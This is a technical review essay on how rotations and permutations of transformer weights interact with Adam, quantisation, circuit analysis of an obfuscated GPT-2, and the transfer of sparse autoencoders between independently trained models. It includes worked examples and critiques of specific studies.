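Gradient descent takes the same step in both cases. Adam's first step is in a different direction, even though the loss is the same function of the same two quantities.

Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, prove in general that rotating the weights rotates the gradient in the same way, so every later step of gradient descent rotates too. The proof suggests why gradient descent should produce no special axes in a transformer with a rotation-invariant normalisation. If the starting weights come from a normal distribution with equal variances, every rotated start is as likely as the original, and each leads to a correspondingly rotated model.

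Adam is sensitive to the choice of basis, but not to reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs, because it applies the same rule to every coordinate and squaring the gradients removes their signs. These changes, called signed permutations, are also the ones that a model with unequal normalisation gains allows without folding the gains into the weights. This explains how Adam could have a preferred basis, but not why the preference takes the form of a few enormous coordinates.

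### How much the axes matter during training

Xie and colleagues minimised a quadratic function of 1,000 variables whose main directions of curvature lay along the axes. After 100 steps, Adam had reduced the loss to 0.00002. On increasingly rotated versions of the same function, it reached 0.00066, 0.00134, 0.00183 and 0.00254, the last more than 100 times the loss without rotation. A variant of Adam that uses one scale for all the variables provably follows a path that rotates with the function, and it reached 0.00405 in every basis.

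When training GPT-2 small, Adam learned fastest in the usual basis, the shared-scale variant was slower, and Adam on a rotated loss was slowest. So most of Adam's advantage on this transformer seems to depend on the usual basis.

Maes and colleagues computed gradients as usual, rotated them, used Adam to compute an update, and rotated the update back before applying it. They varied how widely the rotation mixed the weights. Mixing all the weights of a 124-million-weight GPT-2 slowed training by 16%. It slowed a 22-million-weight vision transformer by 96%, but had little effect on ResNet-50, an older image model. But when the researchers chose the axes from the main directions of each layer's gradient, GPT-2 learned faster than in the standard basis.

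These slowdowns are compatible with the earlier finding that rotated transformers train just as well, because the rotations differ. A global rotation mixes weights from unrelated layers. Rotating the residual stream only mixes the weights that run from different stream coordinates into one neuron, or from one neuron out to different stream coordinates. Maes and colleagues found no slowdown from mixing the weights into a neuron and some from mixing the weights out of one. The 16% figure is therefore about Adam and isn't an estimate of how much rotating the stream slows a transformer's training.

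Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, tested something closer to scrambling by training pairs of transformers. Both copies in a pair initially computed the same function, but one had a random rotation applied to the queries and keys of each head. They then trained on the same data in the same order. In a control pair, neither copy was rotated, but one was perturbed by about 10⁻⁷ to measure how far two copies would diverge from tiny errors alone.

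With Adam, the rotated pair's outputs separated at the first step, by about 10,000 times as much as the control pair's. By the end of training, the rotated pair's query-key matrix products, which don't depend on the basis inside a head, differed by 56%. With plain gradient descent or a shared-scale Adam, the rotated pair stayed as close as the control pair.

The main test, which produced the 56% figure, used a two-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 47. Singh also confirmed the split in a model as wide as GPT-2 small, so the effect is not limited to tiny networks.

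A scrambled model and its original compute the same function as long as their weights stay fixed. If somebody fine-tunes both with Adam, they will generally stop being exactly equivalent, even with identical data. The difference may not matter much in practice. Singh found that averaging the weights of two copies trained from scratch raised the loss by 0.052 nats, even after aligning them, but that averaging copies fine-tuned from the public GPT-2 small did not raise it.

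Rotating activations may also affect interpretability tools trained with Adam. A sparse autoencoder has the same best possible loss on rotated activations, but training with Adam may follow a different path and produce a different dictionary.

*How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett, 2025) gives the most dramatic example, but in the least realistic setting, a two-layer network trained to separate two classes of points in a plane. Adam learned a bent boundary close to the best possible one. When the data were rotated by π/32, less than 6 degrees, Adam learned a straight line that was worse than the one gradient descent found. This shows that a small rotation can change what Adam learns, but not how often that happens in a transformer.

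### Rotating large models to compress them

Engineering work on much larger models provides evidence. Quantisation saves memory and time by storing numbers with fewer bits, but outliers make this harder. A common 4-bit method divides a vector's largest value by 7 to get a step size, then rounds every coordinate to a whole number of steps. One huge coordinate makes the step so large that the small coordinates round to zero.

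For the vector (20, 1, −1, 1), the step is 20/7, or about 2.9, so rounding gives (20, 0, 0, 0) and loses everything except the outlier. Multiplying the vector by a 4 × 4 Hadamard matrix, an orthogonal matrix whose entries differ only in sign, gives (10.5, 8.5, 10.5, 10.5). The step is now 1.5, and rounding gives (10.5, 9, 10.5, 10.5). Rotating back gives (20.25, 0.75, −0.75, 0.75), which is much closer to the original.

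*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to Llama-2 models with up to 70 billion weights. It folded the normalisation gains into the weights and rotated the residual stream with a Hadamard matrix with partly randomised signs. It also added rotations inside the layers. MLP neurons can't be mixed before the activation function, so QuaRot mixes them afterwards and undoes the mixing in the next matrix. It rotates queries and keys after the rotary encoding to avoid the restriction the encoding would otherwise impose. These extra rotations take a little computation each time the model runs.

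The perplexities below are measured on a standard set of Wikipedia articles, and lower is better. All the compressed versions use GPTQ to choose the rounded weights.

| Version of Llama-2 | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 5.47 | 4.88 | 3.32 |
| 4-bit weights, no rotation | 8.25 | 5.65 | 3.87 |
| 4-bit weights, rotated | 5.60 | 5.00 | 3.41 |
| 8-bit weights and activations, rotated | 5.50 | 4.90 | 3.33 |
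| 4-bit weights and activations, rotated (Hadamard) | 6.10 | 5.40 | 3.79 |
| 4-bit weights and activations, rotated (random) | 7.45 | 5.84 | 4.07 |

The second and third rows use the same precision, so comparing them isolates the benefit of rotation. Rotation removes most of the damage that 4-bit weights cause, but the benefit depends on the rounding method. With simple rounding to the nearest value, rotation improved the 7B model only from 6.99 to 6.76.

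The 8-bit row shows that the rotation does little harm, since rotating and rounding together raised perplexity by at most 0.03. Average accuracy on six question-answering and text-completion tasks hardly changed, from 69.82% to 69.81% for the 7B model and from 77.07% to 77.28% for the 70B model. At 4 bits, accuracy fell to 65.64% and 75.98%, and the lower precision is the obvious cause.

A random rotation did worse at 4 bits than a Hadamard matrix, although both leave the model's function unchanged in exact arithmetic. Newer models also degraded more. Ashkboos and colleagues found that 4-bit QuaRot raised the perplexity of Llama-3 70B from 2.86 to 6.66 and cut its average accuracy from 79.94% to 69.21%. An owner who wants a model to be scrambled and heavily compressed can't assume that an arbitrary rotation will work.

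Later methods learn the rotation instead of drawing it at random. *Gauge Quant* (Bento and Seabra, 2026) trained rotations of the value vectors and MLP activations to reduce outliers, and trained the ordinary weights only on the language task. A control model had the same extra training without the rotations, so the comparison separates the effect of rotation from that of precision. At 16 bits, both versions of Llama-2 7B had a perplexity of 4.08. With 4-bit weights, the control's perplexity rose to 13.22 and the rotated version's only to 5.45. Both versions of the much smaller Qwen-2.5 0.5B had a perplexity of 9.56 at 16 bits. With 4-bit weights, it rose to 27.69 for the control and 16.76 for the rotated version.

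These perplexities come from a single passage of 2,048 tokens, so the exact values are not very reliable. Better perplexity also didn't always come with better accuracy. With both weights and activations at 4 bits, the rotated Qwen model's average accuracy was 2.3 percentage points higher than its control's, but the rotated Llama model's was about 1.5 points lower.

Engineers can also try to stop outliers from forming. Bento and Seabra cite a 2025 method that changes both the optimiser and the normalisation during training to make models easier to quantise. The method fits the suspicion about Adam, but because it makes both changes at once, its results can't show which one was responsible.

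### What a rotation removes

A random rotation removes the effects of training on individual coordinates, including outlier dimensions and high kurtosis. Both remain after a permutation, and the outliers' unusual size may help an observer match them with those of a public copy.

Rotating a trained model preserves its function and the effects of whole-vector patches. The experiments above measured loss, perplexity and task accuracy but did not repeat a circuit analysis, so the claim about patching rests on the algebra. The experiments do show that rounding causes very little deviation from the algebra at ordinary precision. At 4 bits, the model's function does change, so a circuit might look different for reasons unrelated to the rotation.

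An observer who expects an Adam-trained model to have heavy-tailed activations, but measures a kurtosis of 3, has reason to suspect a rotation. Principal component analysis can still find an outlier direction if that direction has much more variance than the others. An observer could also search for the rotation that makes the activations as heavy-tailed as possible. This might recover some of the original axes without a public copy of the model, but probably only those along which training had made the activations strongly heavy-tailed.

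A researcher who wants to understand the model's behaviour loses little without these marks. The networks trained with independent rotations had almost no outliers and predicted text just as well, so Elhage and colleagues regard the special axes as a side effect of training rather than something the model needs.

### Directions tied to the model's prediction

Some researchers use "privileged" for directions that matter because of what the model is computing. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Guda argues that the residual stream is organised around the output vector of the token the model is about to predict. If the model is about to predict "Paris", the reference direction is the output vector for "Paris", so it changes with the prompt.

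Guda removes this direction from the activations and sorts what is left by how much it varies across prompts. In ten instruction-tuned models, the group with the most variance had an effective size of only about four dimensions on a set of short, tightly controlled questions. This size grew when the prompts became more diverse, but it showed no clear relation to the width of the stream, which ranged from 2,880 to 8,192 coordinates across all 18 models.

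The post also describes an intervention in which Guda applied a fixed random rotation to one group of directions at every new token while a model wrote a continuation. The rotation acted about 70% of the way through the layers. Rotating the highest-variance group changed the first generated token for 64% of the prompts, and often the model stopped telling a story and began to talk about the request instead. Rotating the next group usually left the text unchanged for several tokens, and the first difference came after 5.6 tokens on average. For 12 random directions, the average was 22.9 tokens. One large model, GPT-OSS 120B, was a partial exception, since rotating the second group changed its first token more often than rotating the first group did.

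These rotations leave the later weights unchanged, so they are not changes of basis. They damage part of the signal, and the results show which parts the later layers rely on.

I think the evidence that the predicted token organises the stream is still weak. The reference direction lies 84 to 87 degrees from the main axes of variance, which Guda finds striking, but two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are typically about 89 degrees apart. Because the reference direction is nearly perpendicular to the main axes, removing it first should barely change them. The intervention may therefore show only that disturbing high-variance directions does more damage than disturbing low-variance ones. A fairer control would match the variance and use some other token as the reference. Guda lists a test with other tokens as an open question and accepts that the random directions are not a clean comparison.

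One result does favour the predicted token. The groups nearest to it in this ordering had more tightly clustered activations, and the trend was steeper than in an ordinary principal component analysis. The ordinary analysis reproduced 80% of the trend on the simplest prompts but only 46% on the most varied.

Even if the claim is right, it describes a different kind of privilege from the one Adam seems to create. A proper rotation preserves every angle and variance in Guda's analysis, so a researcher could still find the whole structure in a rotated copy by using that copy's output matrix. However, the rotation would remove the outlier coordinates.

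## The GPT-2 experiment that asked the question directly

The engineers who rotated trained models measured loss and accuracy but did not look for circuits. In June 2025, Florencio and Barton, then undergraduates, looked for one by comparing the published GPT-2 small with a model of the same design that they had trained on scrambled input. They concluded that obfuscation makes detailed analysis harder but leaves the broad circuit in place.

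The experiment doesn't support the first half of that conclusion. The scrambling changes only the numbers that stand for tokens, and anyone who knows the new numbering can undo it by reordering the rows of one matrix. The observed differences between the two models probably have other causes.

### Training on a renumbered vocabulary

Florencio and Barton introduce several obfuscation schemes, including some that permute hidden states and some that apply a secret linear map to the embedding matrix. Their experiment uses a simpler one, which they call a seeded tokenizer. It loads GPT-2's vocabulary, draws one random permutation of the token numbers, and uses it from then on. Text still splits into the same tokens, but each token has a new number.

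The idea comes from PermLLM, a much more elaborate 2024 system for private inference. PermLLM shuffles the values that enter each computationally intensive nonlinear step, draws a new permutation for every run, and uses secret sharing so that neither party learns the other's prompts or weights. The seeded tokenizer uses only a random permutation, which stays fixed.

Florencio and Barton trained the new model, which had 124 million weights, from random values on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages with 10 billion tokens. OpenAI trained the original GPT-2 on text it collected from links on Reddit and never released. Florencio and Barton decided when to stop training using GPT-2 small's score of 29.55% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense with four options per question. Guessing would score 25%, so even an equal score would be weak evidence that two models have similar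 abilities. The paper doesn't give the new model's final score or loss.

Both models then completed eight sentences of the "John and Mary" kind, made by using each of four templates twice and repeating a different name each time. The sentences are almost the same as those in *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the popular interpretability library TransformerLens. The tutorial, which openly gives up some rigour for speed, reports an average logit difference of 3.55 for the published GPT-2 small, with individual values from 1.72 to 5.77. Florencio and Barton give no such figure for their own model.

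Eight prompts is a small sample for judging whether one model's effects are more spread out than another's. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers usually find circuits using one narrow prompt format, and that it is unclear how well those circuits generalise to other formats of the same task.

### What the two models looked like

Florencio and Barton ran the model on a corrupted prompt, which repeats the other name, and patched in activations from a clean prompt. They patched the residual stream, the attention and MLP parts of each layer, and single heads, and measured how far the logit difference recovered. They also used direct logit attribution. Below, 9.6 means layer 9, head 6.

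| Test | Published GPT-2 small | Model trained on renumbered tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | Layer 9 helps most, through heads 9.6 and 9.9; heads 10.7 and 11.10 work against the right answer | No visible difference in heads or layers |
| Patching the residual stream | Effects are concentrated at the second subject token, then move to the final token around layers 6 to 8 | Same route, but more diffuse, with layers 9 to 11 still active |
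| Patching attention layers | Layers 7 to 9 help; layers 10 and 11 do nothing or harm | Layers 8 to 10 matter more, with negative effects at the final token and positive ones at the second subject |
| Patching MLPs | Only the first one matters much | Same |
| Patching single heads | 9.6 and 9.9 help; 10.7 and 11.10 harm | 9.6 and 9.9 no longer help consistently; more heads have negative effects |

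The second subject token is the repeated "John", though the paper at one point wrongly identifies it as the indirect object, "Mary". The route from the repeated "John" to the final "to" appears in both models and is the main evidence that the circuit survives.

Florencio and Barton attribute the differences to obfuscation. They suggest that the second subject is harder to interpret in obfuscated form, so later layers must do extra work to make the information usable, which they call a "representational tax". They conclude that obfuscation is a useful but not absolute layer of privacy, because it hinders fine-grained reverse engineering while leaving the coarse computation open to a safety audit.

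The abstract goes further and reports that, for an analyst who doesn't know the secret map, token-level attributions become too noisy to reconstruct users' prompts. But the results include no attempt to reconstruct a prompt, and the experiments used the map, so the findings describe what an analyst who has it sees. The tokenizer saved the map for all later experiments, and nobody could have typed in the sentence about John and Mary without it.

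### Problems in the comparison

The first and last rows of the table are hard to reconcile. Florencio and Barton write in their discussion of logit attribution that the same heads dominate in both models and only individual neurons differ. But they write in their discussion of head patching that heads 9.6 and 9.9 lose their clear role in the obfuscated model.

Logit attribution measures only a head's direct effect on the output, whereas patching also includes how later layers respond to that head. So a head could look equally important in both models by logit attribution but not by patching.

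A model trained from scratch would still be very unlikely to use the same head numbers. The twelve heads in a layer start from the same random distribution and are trained the same way, so each is equally likely to end up with a given job. Even if the new model also had two strong positive heads in layer 9 and one negative head in each of layers 10 and 11, the chance that they would be 9.6, 9.9, 10.7 and 11.10 is 1/66 × 1/12 × 1/12, or 1 in 9,504.

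The patching figures are labeled by model, but the logit attribution figures aren't. Perhaps the attribution results come only from the published GPT-2, since they match the TransformerLens tutorial, which lists the same four heads. The claim that heads 9.6 and 9.9 lose their role is more believable but less interesting, because head 9.6 in one model has no connection to head 9.6 in another. A fair comparison would look for whichever heads had taken on that role.

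Florencio and Barton also write that the published model has finished most of its reasoning by layer 8 and that later layers mostly pass the result along, but their logit attribution gives layer 9 the largest contribution. The tutorial shows how both measurements can be right. By the end of layer 8, the final token has received the information about which name is repeated, so pasting in its stream from the clean prompt recovers nearly all of the logit difference. The name movers in layer 9 still have to use that information to copy the right name, so patching the stream shows where the information is but not whether the remaining layers are idle.

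Another possible cause of the diffuse effects is the scale of the plots. The paper reports relative changes in logit difference. In the tutorial's version of this measure, the patched value is converted to

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted),

so 0 means no improvement and 1 means full recovery. The published GPT-2 scores 3.55 on clean prompts and −3.55 on corrupted ones, a gap of 7.1. A stray effect of 0.35 therefore appears as 5%. If the other model scored only 0.5 and −0.5, the same stray effect would appear as 35%. If it preferred the wrong name on average, the denominator would be negative and every helpful patch would look harmful. Without the model's logit difference, readers can't tell how much of the diffuseness and the reversed signs comes from weaker performance on the task.

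### Renumbering leaves the circuit alone

Suppose we put the rows of the embedding matrix in Florencio and Barton's finished model back in GPT-2's usual order. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its output, so the output scores return to their usual order too. The model now accepts ordinary token numbers and has no obfuscation left. But it still looks up the same vector for "John", so every stream vector, attention weight and neuron has the same value as before, and the patching plots would be just as diffuse.

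The embedding lookup already translates each token number into a vector, so no later layer has to decode anything. Florencio and Barton nearly make this point when they write that the shuffled representation is functionally equivalent once the embedding and output layers are reordered.

Training on renumbered tokens doesn't lead to different weights than ordinary training, so obfuscation doesn't matter in this way either. An example with a vocabulary of three tokens and vectors with two coordinates can show why.

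| Token | Ordinary number | New number | Starting vector in both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| "John" | 0 | 2 | (1, 0) |
| "Mary" | 1 | 0 | (0, 1) |
| "gave" | 2 | 1 | (1, 1) |

The ordinary model receives "John gave" as 0, 2 and the other model receives it as 2, 1, but both look up the embedding vectors (1, 0) and then (1, 1). In general, let π(t) be the new number of token t. The second model starts with an embedding matrix E′ whose row π(t) equals row t of the ordinary model's matrix E. All other starting weights are the same, and both models get the same text in the same order.

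1. For any token t in the text, the second model looks up row π(t) of E′, which is row t of E. The stream starts with the same vectors, and since all the other weights match, every later activation matches too.
2. The second model gives token π(t) the score that the ordinary model gives t. The softmax only needs the set of scores, not their order, so the probability of the correct next token is the same, and so is the loss.
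3. The gradients of the other weights are therefore identical, and the gradient of row π(t) in E′ equals the gradient of row t in E.
4. AdamW, the version of Adam that Florencio and Barton used, updates each weight from its own value and its own history of gradients. Their training also shrinks the whole gradient when its length exceeds 1, but reordering rows doesn't change that length. After the update, row π(t) of E′ still equals row t of E.
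5. The two models now stand in the same relation as at the start, so the argument applies to every later step.

At the end of training, the second model is the first with its embedding rows reordered, and the residual stream is in the same basis in both. This is a much weaker change than rotating the stream before training. Adam does not keep the outputs of a rotated and an unrotated model equal during training, as *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) also notes.

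Steps 3 to 5 are a case of a general result, proved by Xie and colleagues, that reordering does not affect Adam. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) proves a related result for networks that learn modular addition as a classification task, and extends it to Adam.

Florencio and Barton drew the embeddings at random, with the same standard deviation for every token, rather than starting from a reordered copy of an ordinary model's weights. If the draws are independent, a reordered embedding table is as likely as the original, so training on renumbered text produces each circuit with the same probability as ordinary training. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (2020) lists the same conditions for permutation equivariance in simpler networks: Adam, independent starting weights drawn from one distribution, and a penalty that treats all weights alike. A particular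 renumbered model can still differ from a particular ordinary one, but only in the way that two ordinary models with different random seeds differ.

Researchers have renumbered tokens before because it changes so little. *Identifying Necessary Elements for BERT's Multilinguality* (2020) adds 2,048 to every token number to create "Fake-English", a second language with exactly the same grammar and statistics as English. The paper studies how one model handles two languages, so its training data includes both sets of tokens, whereas Florencio and Barton trained their model only on the renumbered set.

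### What else differed

The two models in the study differ in their starting weights, training text, training run and token numbers. Only the renumbering of tokens is obfuscation, and it should have no systematic effect. The study has no third model trained like the obfuscated one but with ordinary token numbers, so it can't separate the effect of renumbering from the effects of the other differences.

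Ordinary retraining can produce a similar pattern. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, retrained GPT-2 small and smaller models from different seeds and found that the residual stream varied less than the attention heads. Florencio and Barton also found a stable route through the stream and larger differences between heads. Florencio and Barton's training text may also have mattered, because educational pages might contain fewer sentences about two named people than pages linked from Reddit do.

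The surviving route suggests that two models trained separately on different text can solve this task in a broadly similar way. But it doesn't show whether a circuit survives scrambling, because the second model's activations were never scrambled.

### A decisive test

As of December 2026, the paper appears to have had no revision, published reply or replication. However, Florencio and Barton have released their code, and the most informative missing test requires no new training.

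That test would rotate the residual stream of one fixed model and repeat the whole analysis. Either the published GPT-2 small or Florencio and Barton's model would work. Karasan has a good check that a rotation preserves the model's behaviour. On ten prompts, the chosen tokens had to stay the same and the relative error in the logits had to be below 0.0001. For a model with LayerNorm, Karasan drew random rotations that leave the all-ones vector unchanged, which avoids converting the model to RMSNorm, though the learned gains still have to be folded into the weights.

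According to the algebra, every entry in every patching plot should stay the same up to rounding, with 9.6 and 9.9 still the leading heads. The researcher should also patch single coordinates, whose effects should change, because a bug that left the model unrotated would also leave the plots unchanged and could be mistaken for confirmation. A second version could permute the stream's coordinates. The plots should again stay the same, but the single-coordinate effects should only move to new positions.

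The base-model analysis already includes a small test of this kind. TransformerLens loads GPT-2 with its gains folded in and its attention matrices rewritten in ways that don't affect the output. As Florencio and Barton describe it, the rewriting decomposes the product of a head's query and key matrices as USVᵀ, where S is diagonal, and uses U√S for the queries and V√S for the keys. This is a change of basis inside the head, and the tutorial still finds name movers that Wang and colleagues had identified.

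Testing the effect of training requires training models on the same text from several seeds, with and without renumbered tokens. The most precise comparison uses matched pairs, where the renumbered model starts with a reordered copy of the ordinary model's embeddings. The two should remain equal apart from rounding. Because rounding errors can grow over a long training run, a third copy should keep the ordinary token numbers but start with a tiny random change to its weights. Renumbering should cause no more divergence than that change.

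A researcher could also train the models from unrelated starting weights, for example five with ordinary numbers and five with new ones. This much training is realistic, since Bali and colleagues trained five copies of GPT-2 small for each configuration. The researcher would have to match heads by what they attend to rather than by number. If renumbering has no effect, an ordinary and a renumbered model should differ on average about as much as two models of the same kind.

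Ten models are enough for a simple significance test. There are 126 ways to split them into two groups of five. If renumbering has no effect, each split is equally likely to show the largest gap, so the true split has a 1/126 chance of doing so, or about 0.8%. With three models of each kind, there would be only ten splits, and even the clearest possible result would have a 10% chance of arising by luck.

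The remaining control concerns the secret map. Analysts would study the same renumbered model under three conditions, which the original study doesn't separate.

| What the analyst uses | What the algebra predicts |
|---|---|
| The correct map | The same results as in the model with its embedding rows put back in order |
| No map, but the same prompts as lists of new token numbers | The same attention weights, patching effects and ablation effects, but no words attached to them |
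| GPT-2's standard numbering, by mistake | Prompts made of unrelated tokens, and logit differences between two arbitrary tokens |

In the third condition, a repeated "John" would still be a repeated token in the model's input, but probably not a name. Nothing would push the logit difference toward either answer, so it could easily be close to zero, and dividing by it would make the patching plots very noisy. The study's abstract describes this kind of noise, although nothing in the paper shows that its tools used the wrong numbering.

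Only the second condition matters for privacy, and its difficulty depends on what else the analyst has. *DeepInvert* (2026) reports that matching reordered embeddings to a public set often works. This would be harder against Florencio and Barton's model, because they trained it from scratch and its vectors have no exact public counterpart. But *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (2026) notes that a fixed renumbering preserves token frequencies, and the analyst could compare these with the frequencies in the public FineWeb-Edu dataset. A fair test should therefore give the analyst a realistic stream of renumbered text as well as the weights, and record separately how many heads they identify and how many words they recover.

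## Independently trained models as naturally scrambled copies

Training a transformer twice from different random starting weights produces two models that behave much alike but use different bases for their residual streams. Which coordinate gets which role is random, because neither the task nor the optimiser determines it.

Two independently trained models might be rotated copies of each other. If they are, they have the same circuits, and a researcher who finds the rotation can transfer every probe and SAE from one to the other. This is not guaranteed, because the two training runs start from unrelated weights. The models might instead be only roughly similar, or solve the task in different ways, and we can find out which only by experiment.

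### Fitting a rotation

To look for a rotation, we run both models on the same text and record their streams at the same layer. Let X and Y be the two tables of activations, with the average of each column subtracted, so that row i of each table describes the same token in the same text. A Procrustes fit finds the orthogonal matrix R that minimises

‖XR − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(RᵀXᵀY),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on R, so we need to make the trace as large as possible. The singular value decomposition writes XᵀY as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal with no negative entries. The solution is

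R = UVᵀ,

which *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) credits to a 1966 paper by Schönemann and uses to align one model's activations across languages.

The two-coordinate example illustrates the fit, if we skip the subtraction of averages. The original streams were (3, 4) and (5, 0), and the rotated ones were (−1.4, 4.8) and (3, 4), so XᵀY has rows (10.8, 34.4) and (−5.6, 19.2). For a rotation Q with rows (c, s) and (−s, c), the trace of QᵀXᵀY is 30c + 40s, which is largest when c = 0.6 and s = 0.8. These values give the matrix that produced the rotated streams.

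The fit is perfect here because Y is a rotated copy of X. A Procrustes fit returns a rotation for any two tables, even unrelated ones, so the test is how well that rotation works afterwards. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) lists three requirements for the method: matching examples, equal numbers of coordinates, and a relationship that is close to linear. Two runs of the same architecture on the same text meet the first two.

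### Moving an SAE between training runs

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, the independent researcher Jordan McCann tested whether one rotation is enough to transfer an SAE from one model to another. Some of the models were two-layer transformers with about 104,000 weights and 64 stream coordinates. Given a sequence of three kinds of brackets, they output how many brackets were still open and whether the sequence was valid so far. The other models came from nine public training runs of Pythia-70m, a language model with about 70 million weights and 512 stream coordinates.

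McCann scored each SAE by explained variance. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and predicting the average activation every time scores 0. When McCann applied an SAE from one bracket model to the stream of another, it scored below 0 at every internal site. On Pythia, the average score ranged from −2.11 to 0.75, depending on the site, and was negative from the end of the third layer onwards. After a single Procrustes rotation, the same SAEs scored 0.976 to 0.990 on the bracket models and 0.85 to 0.99 on Pythia, without retraining.

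The basis also drifts within a single run. An SAE from step 3,000 of one Pythia run scored −0.86 on the final model at the same layer, and 0.73 after a fitted rotation. The test covered only one pair of checkpoints at one layer.

McCann concludes that the rotation R between the two bases is uniformly random. Part of the evidence is that ‖R − I‖ averaged 31.99 on Pythia, close to the √(2 × 512) = 32 predicted for a random rotation. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because ‖R − I‖² = 1,024 − 2 tr(R) for any orthogonal matrix of this size, so the result shows only that the diagonal entries of R sum to nearly zero. A permutation that moves every coordinate would give exactly 32. McCann also found that the eigenvalues of R were spread evenly around a circle, but so are those of a permutation that moves all the coordinates in a single cycle. A separate check does rule out a plain permutation,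 because the nearest one was 29.6 away from R.

Another result is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. McCann trained a separate SAE on each Pythia run and compared the dictionaries without rotating them. At the intermediate layers, the average cosine between a direction and its best match was 0.91 to 0.93. If the runs differed by a random rotation, the best match among a few thousand directions would typically have a cosine below 0.2.

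McCann's explanation is that the decoders align while the encoders read from a rotated basis, but in a rotated copy the decoder directions would be rotated too. Perhaps all the SAEs started from the same random directions and many of these barely moved during training. The high cosines would then be weak evidence about the models.

### Are the models the same up to rotation?

The recovered reconstruction scores are weak evidence of shared features. McCann also gave a bracket model's SAE random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, and the reconstructions scored 0.94 to 0.98. That is almost as high as the score for another model's rotated activations, even though the noise has none of the model's features. An SAE with many more directions than coordinates can approximate most vectors with roughly the right distribution.

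McCann also ran stricter tests. One test involved rotating one model's activations, passing both models' activations through the same SAE, and measuring whether each feature was active on the same tokens to the same degree. For another, McCann aligned one bracket model's weights with another's as closely as possible by reordering heads and neurons and rotating the stream, then used the second model to predict how much the loss would rise when each component of the first was ablated.

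| Test | Exact rotated copy | Bracket models | Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance after rotation | same as in the original | 0.976 to 0.990 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Correlation of feature activity after rotation | 1 | 0.27 to 0.74 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Correlation of predicted and measured ablation effects | 1 | 0.52 to 0.69 | not tested |
| Largest weight error after the best alignment | 0 | 0.26 to 0.30 | not tested |

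The rotation captures some real shared structure, since the feature correlations on Pythia were only 0.01 to 0.08 without it. But even with the rotation they were 0.25 to 0.44, far below what a rotated copy would give. Differences between dictionaries can't explain this gap, because both models used the same SAE.

The ablation test covers only ten components, so its correlations are imprecise. McCann searched for one rotation that would match both the weights and the activations and didn't find one. The weight error was hundreds of times larger than the limit of 0.001 that McCann had set in advance, even though the bracket models gave nearly identical answers. The search aligned a model with itself almost perfectly, but a better check would have been to scramble a model deliberately and see whether the search could undo it.

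The evidence on steering vectors is less complete. McCann built three vectors on one Pythia run, for sentiment, names and the size of numbers, and added them to other runs without rotating them. The vectors changed the other runs' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the original's. McCann measured only the size of the change, so we can't tell whether, for example, the sentiment vector made the text more positive.

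A steering vector for bracket depth transferred almost perfectly between bracket models that shared fixed input and output weights, because the shared output weights determine its direction. Another vector needed about four times the usual strength. According to the paper's abstract, a fitted rotation also transfers steering vectors, but the experiments tested only unrotated vectors.

McCann's results support the claim that a rotation lines up much of what separately trained models represent, but they count against the stronger claim that the models are the same apart from a rotation.

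### SAE features differ even within one model

A mismatch between two SAE dictionaries doesn't always mean that the models differ. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that two SAEs trained on the same activations of Llama 3 8B, with different random seeds, shared only 30% of their features. The basis was identical, so the differences must come from training the SAEs.

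The overlap also depends on the size of the dictionary. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) found matches across seeds for 91.8% of features in dictionaries of 512, but only 54.5% in dictionaries of 32,768. An SAE's features have no natural order, so researchers match two dictionaries by looking for the permutation that best pairs their features. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov) uses the same idea to follow features from one layer of a model to the next.

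Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing if another SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. The unstable features often responded to superficial patterns, such as word fragments, and removing them did little damage to the model's predictions.

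The unstable features still lay in much the same subspace each time. Two SAEs can describe the same plane with different pairs of directions, so features can fail to match even when the SAEs have found the same structure. Gerasimov and colleagues think this explains much of the instability.

Features that point the same way may be active on different inputs, so removing them can have different effects. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this in image models by removing a feature and, separately, its match from another sparse autoencoder (SAE). A pair passed if the difference between the two effects was at most half the size of the original feature's effect. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches.

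Anyone who compares SAEs from two models should therefore first measure how much two SAEs trained on the same model differ. Only a difference beyond that level is evidence that the models themselves differ.

### Matching weights

Researchers studied permutations between networks before they studied rotations. One common test is to average the weights of two trained networks. If the networks differ only in the order of their neurons, averaging their raw weights usually produces a network that works badly, but averaging them after putting the neurons in the same order produces one that works as well as the originals. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss at any point on the straight line between the two sets of weights exceeds a weighted average of the two networks' own losses.

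*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) popularised this approach with several ways of finding the best permutation. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) reports that this and later work found barriers of less than 2% extra error in wide networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. On the larger ImageNet dataset, barriers shrank as networks became wider but stayed large.

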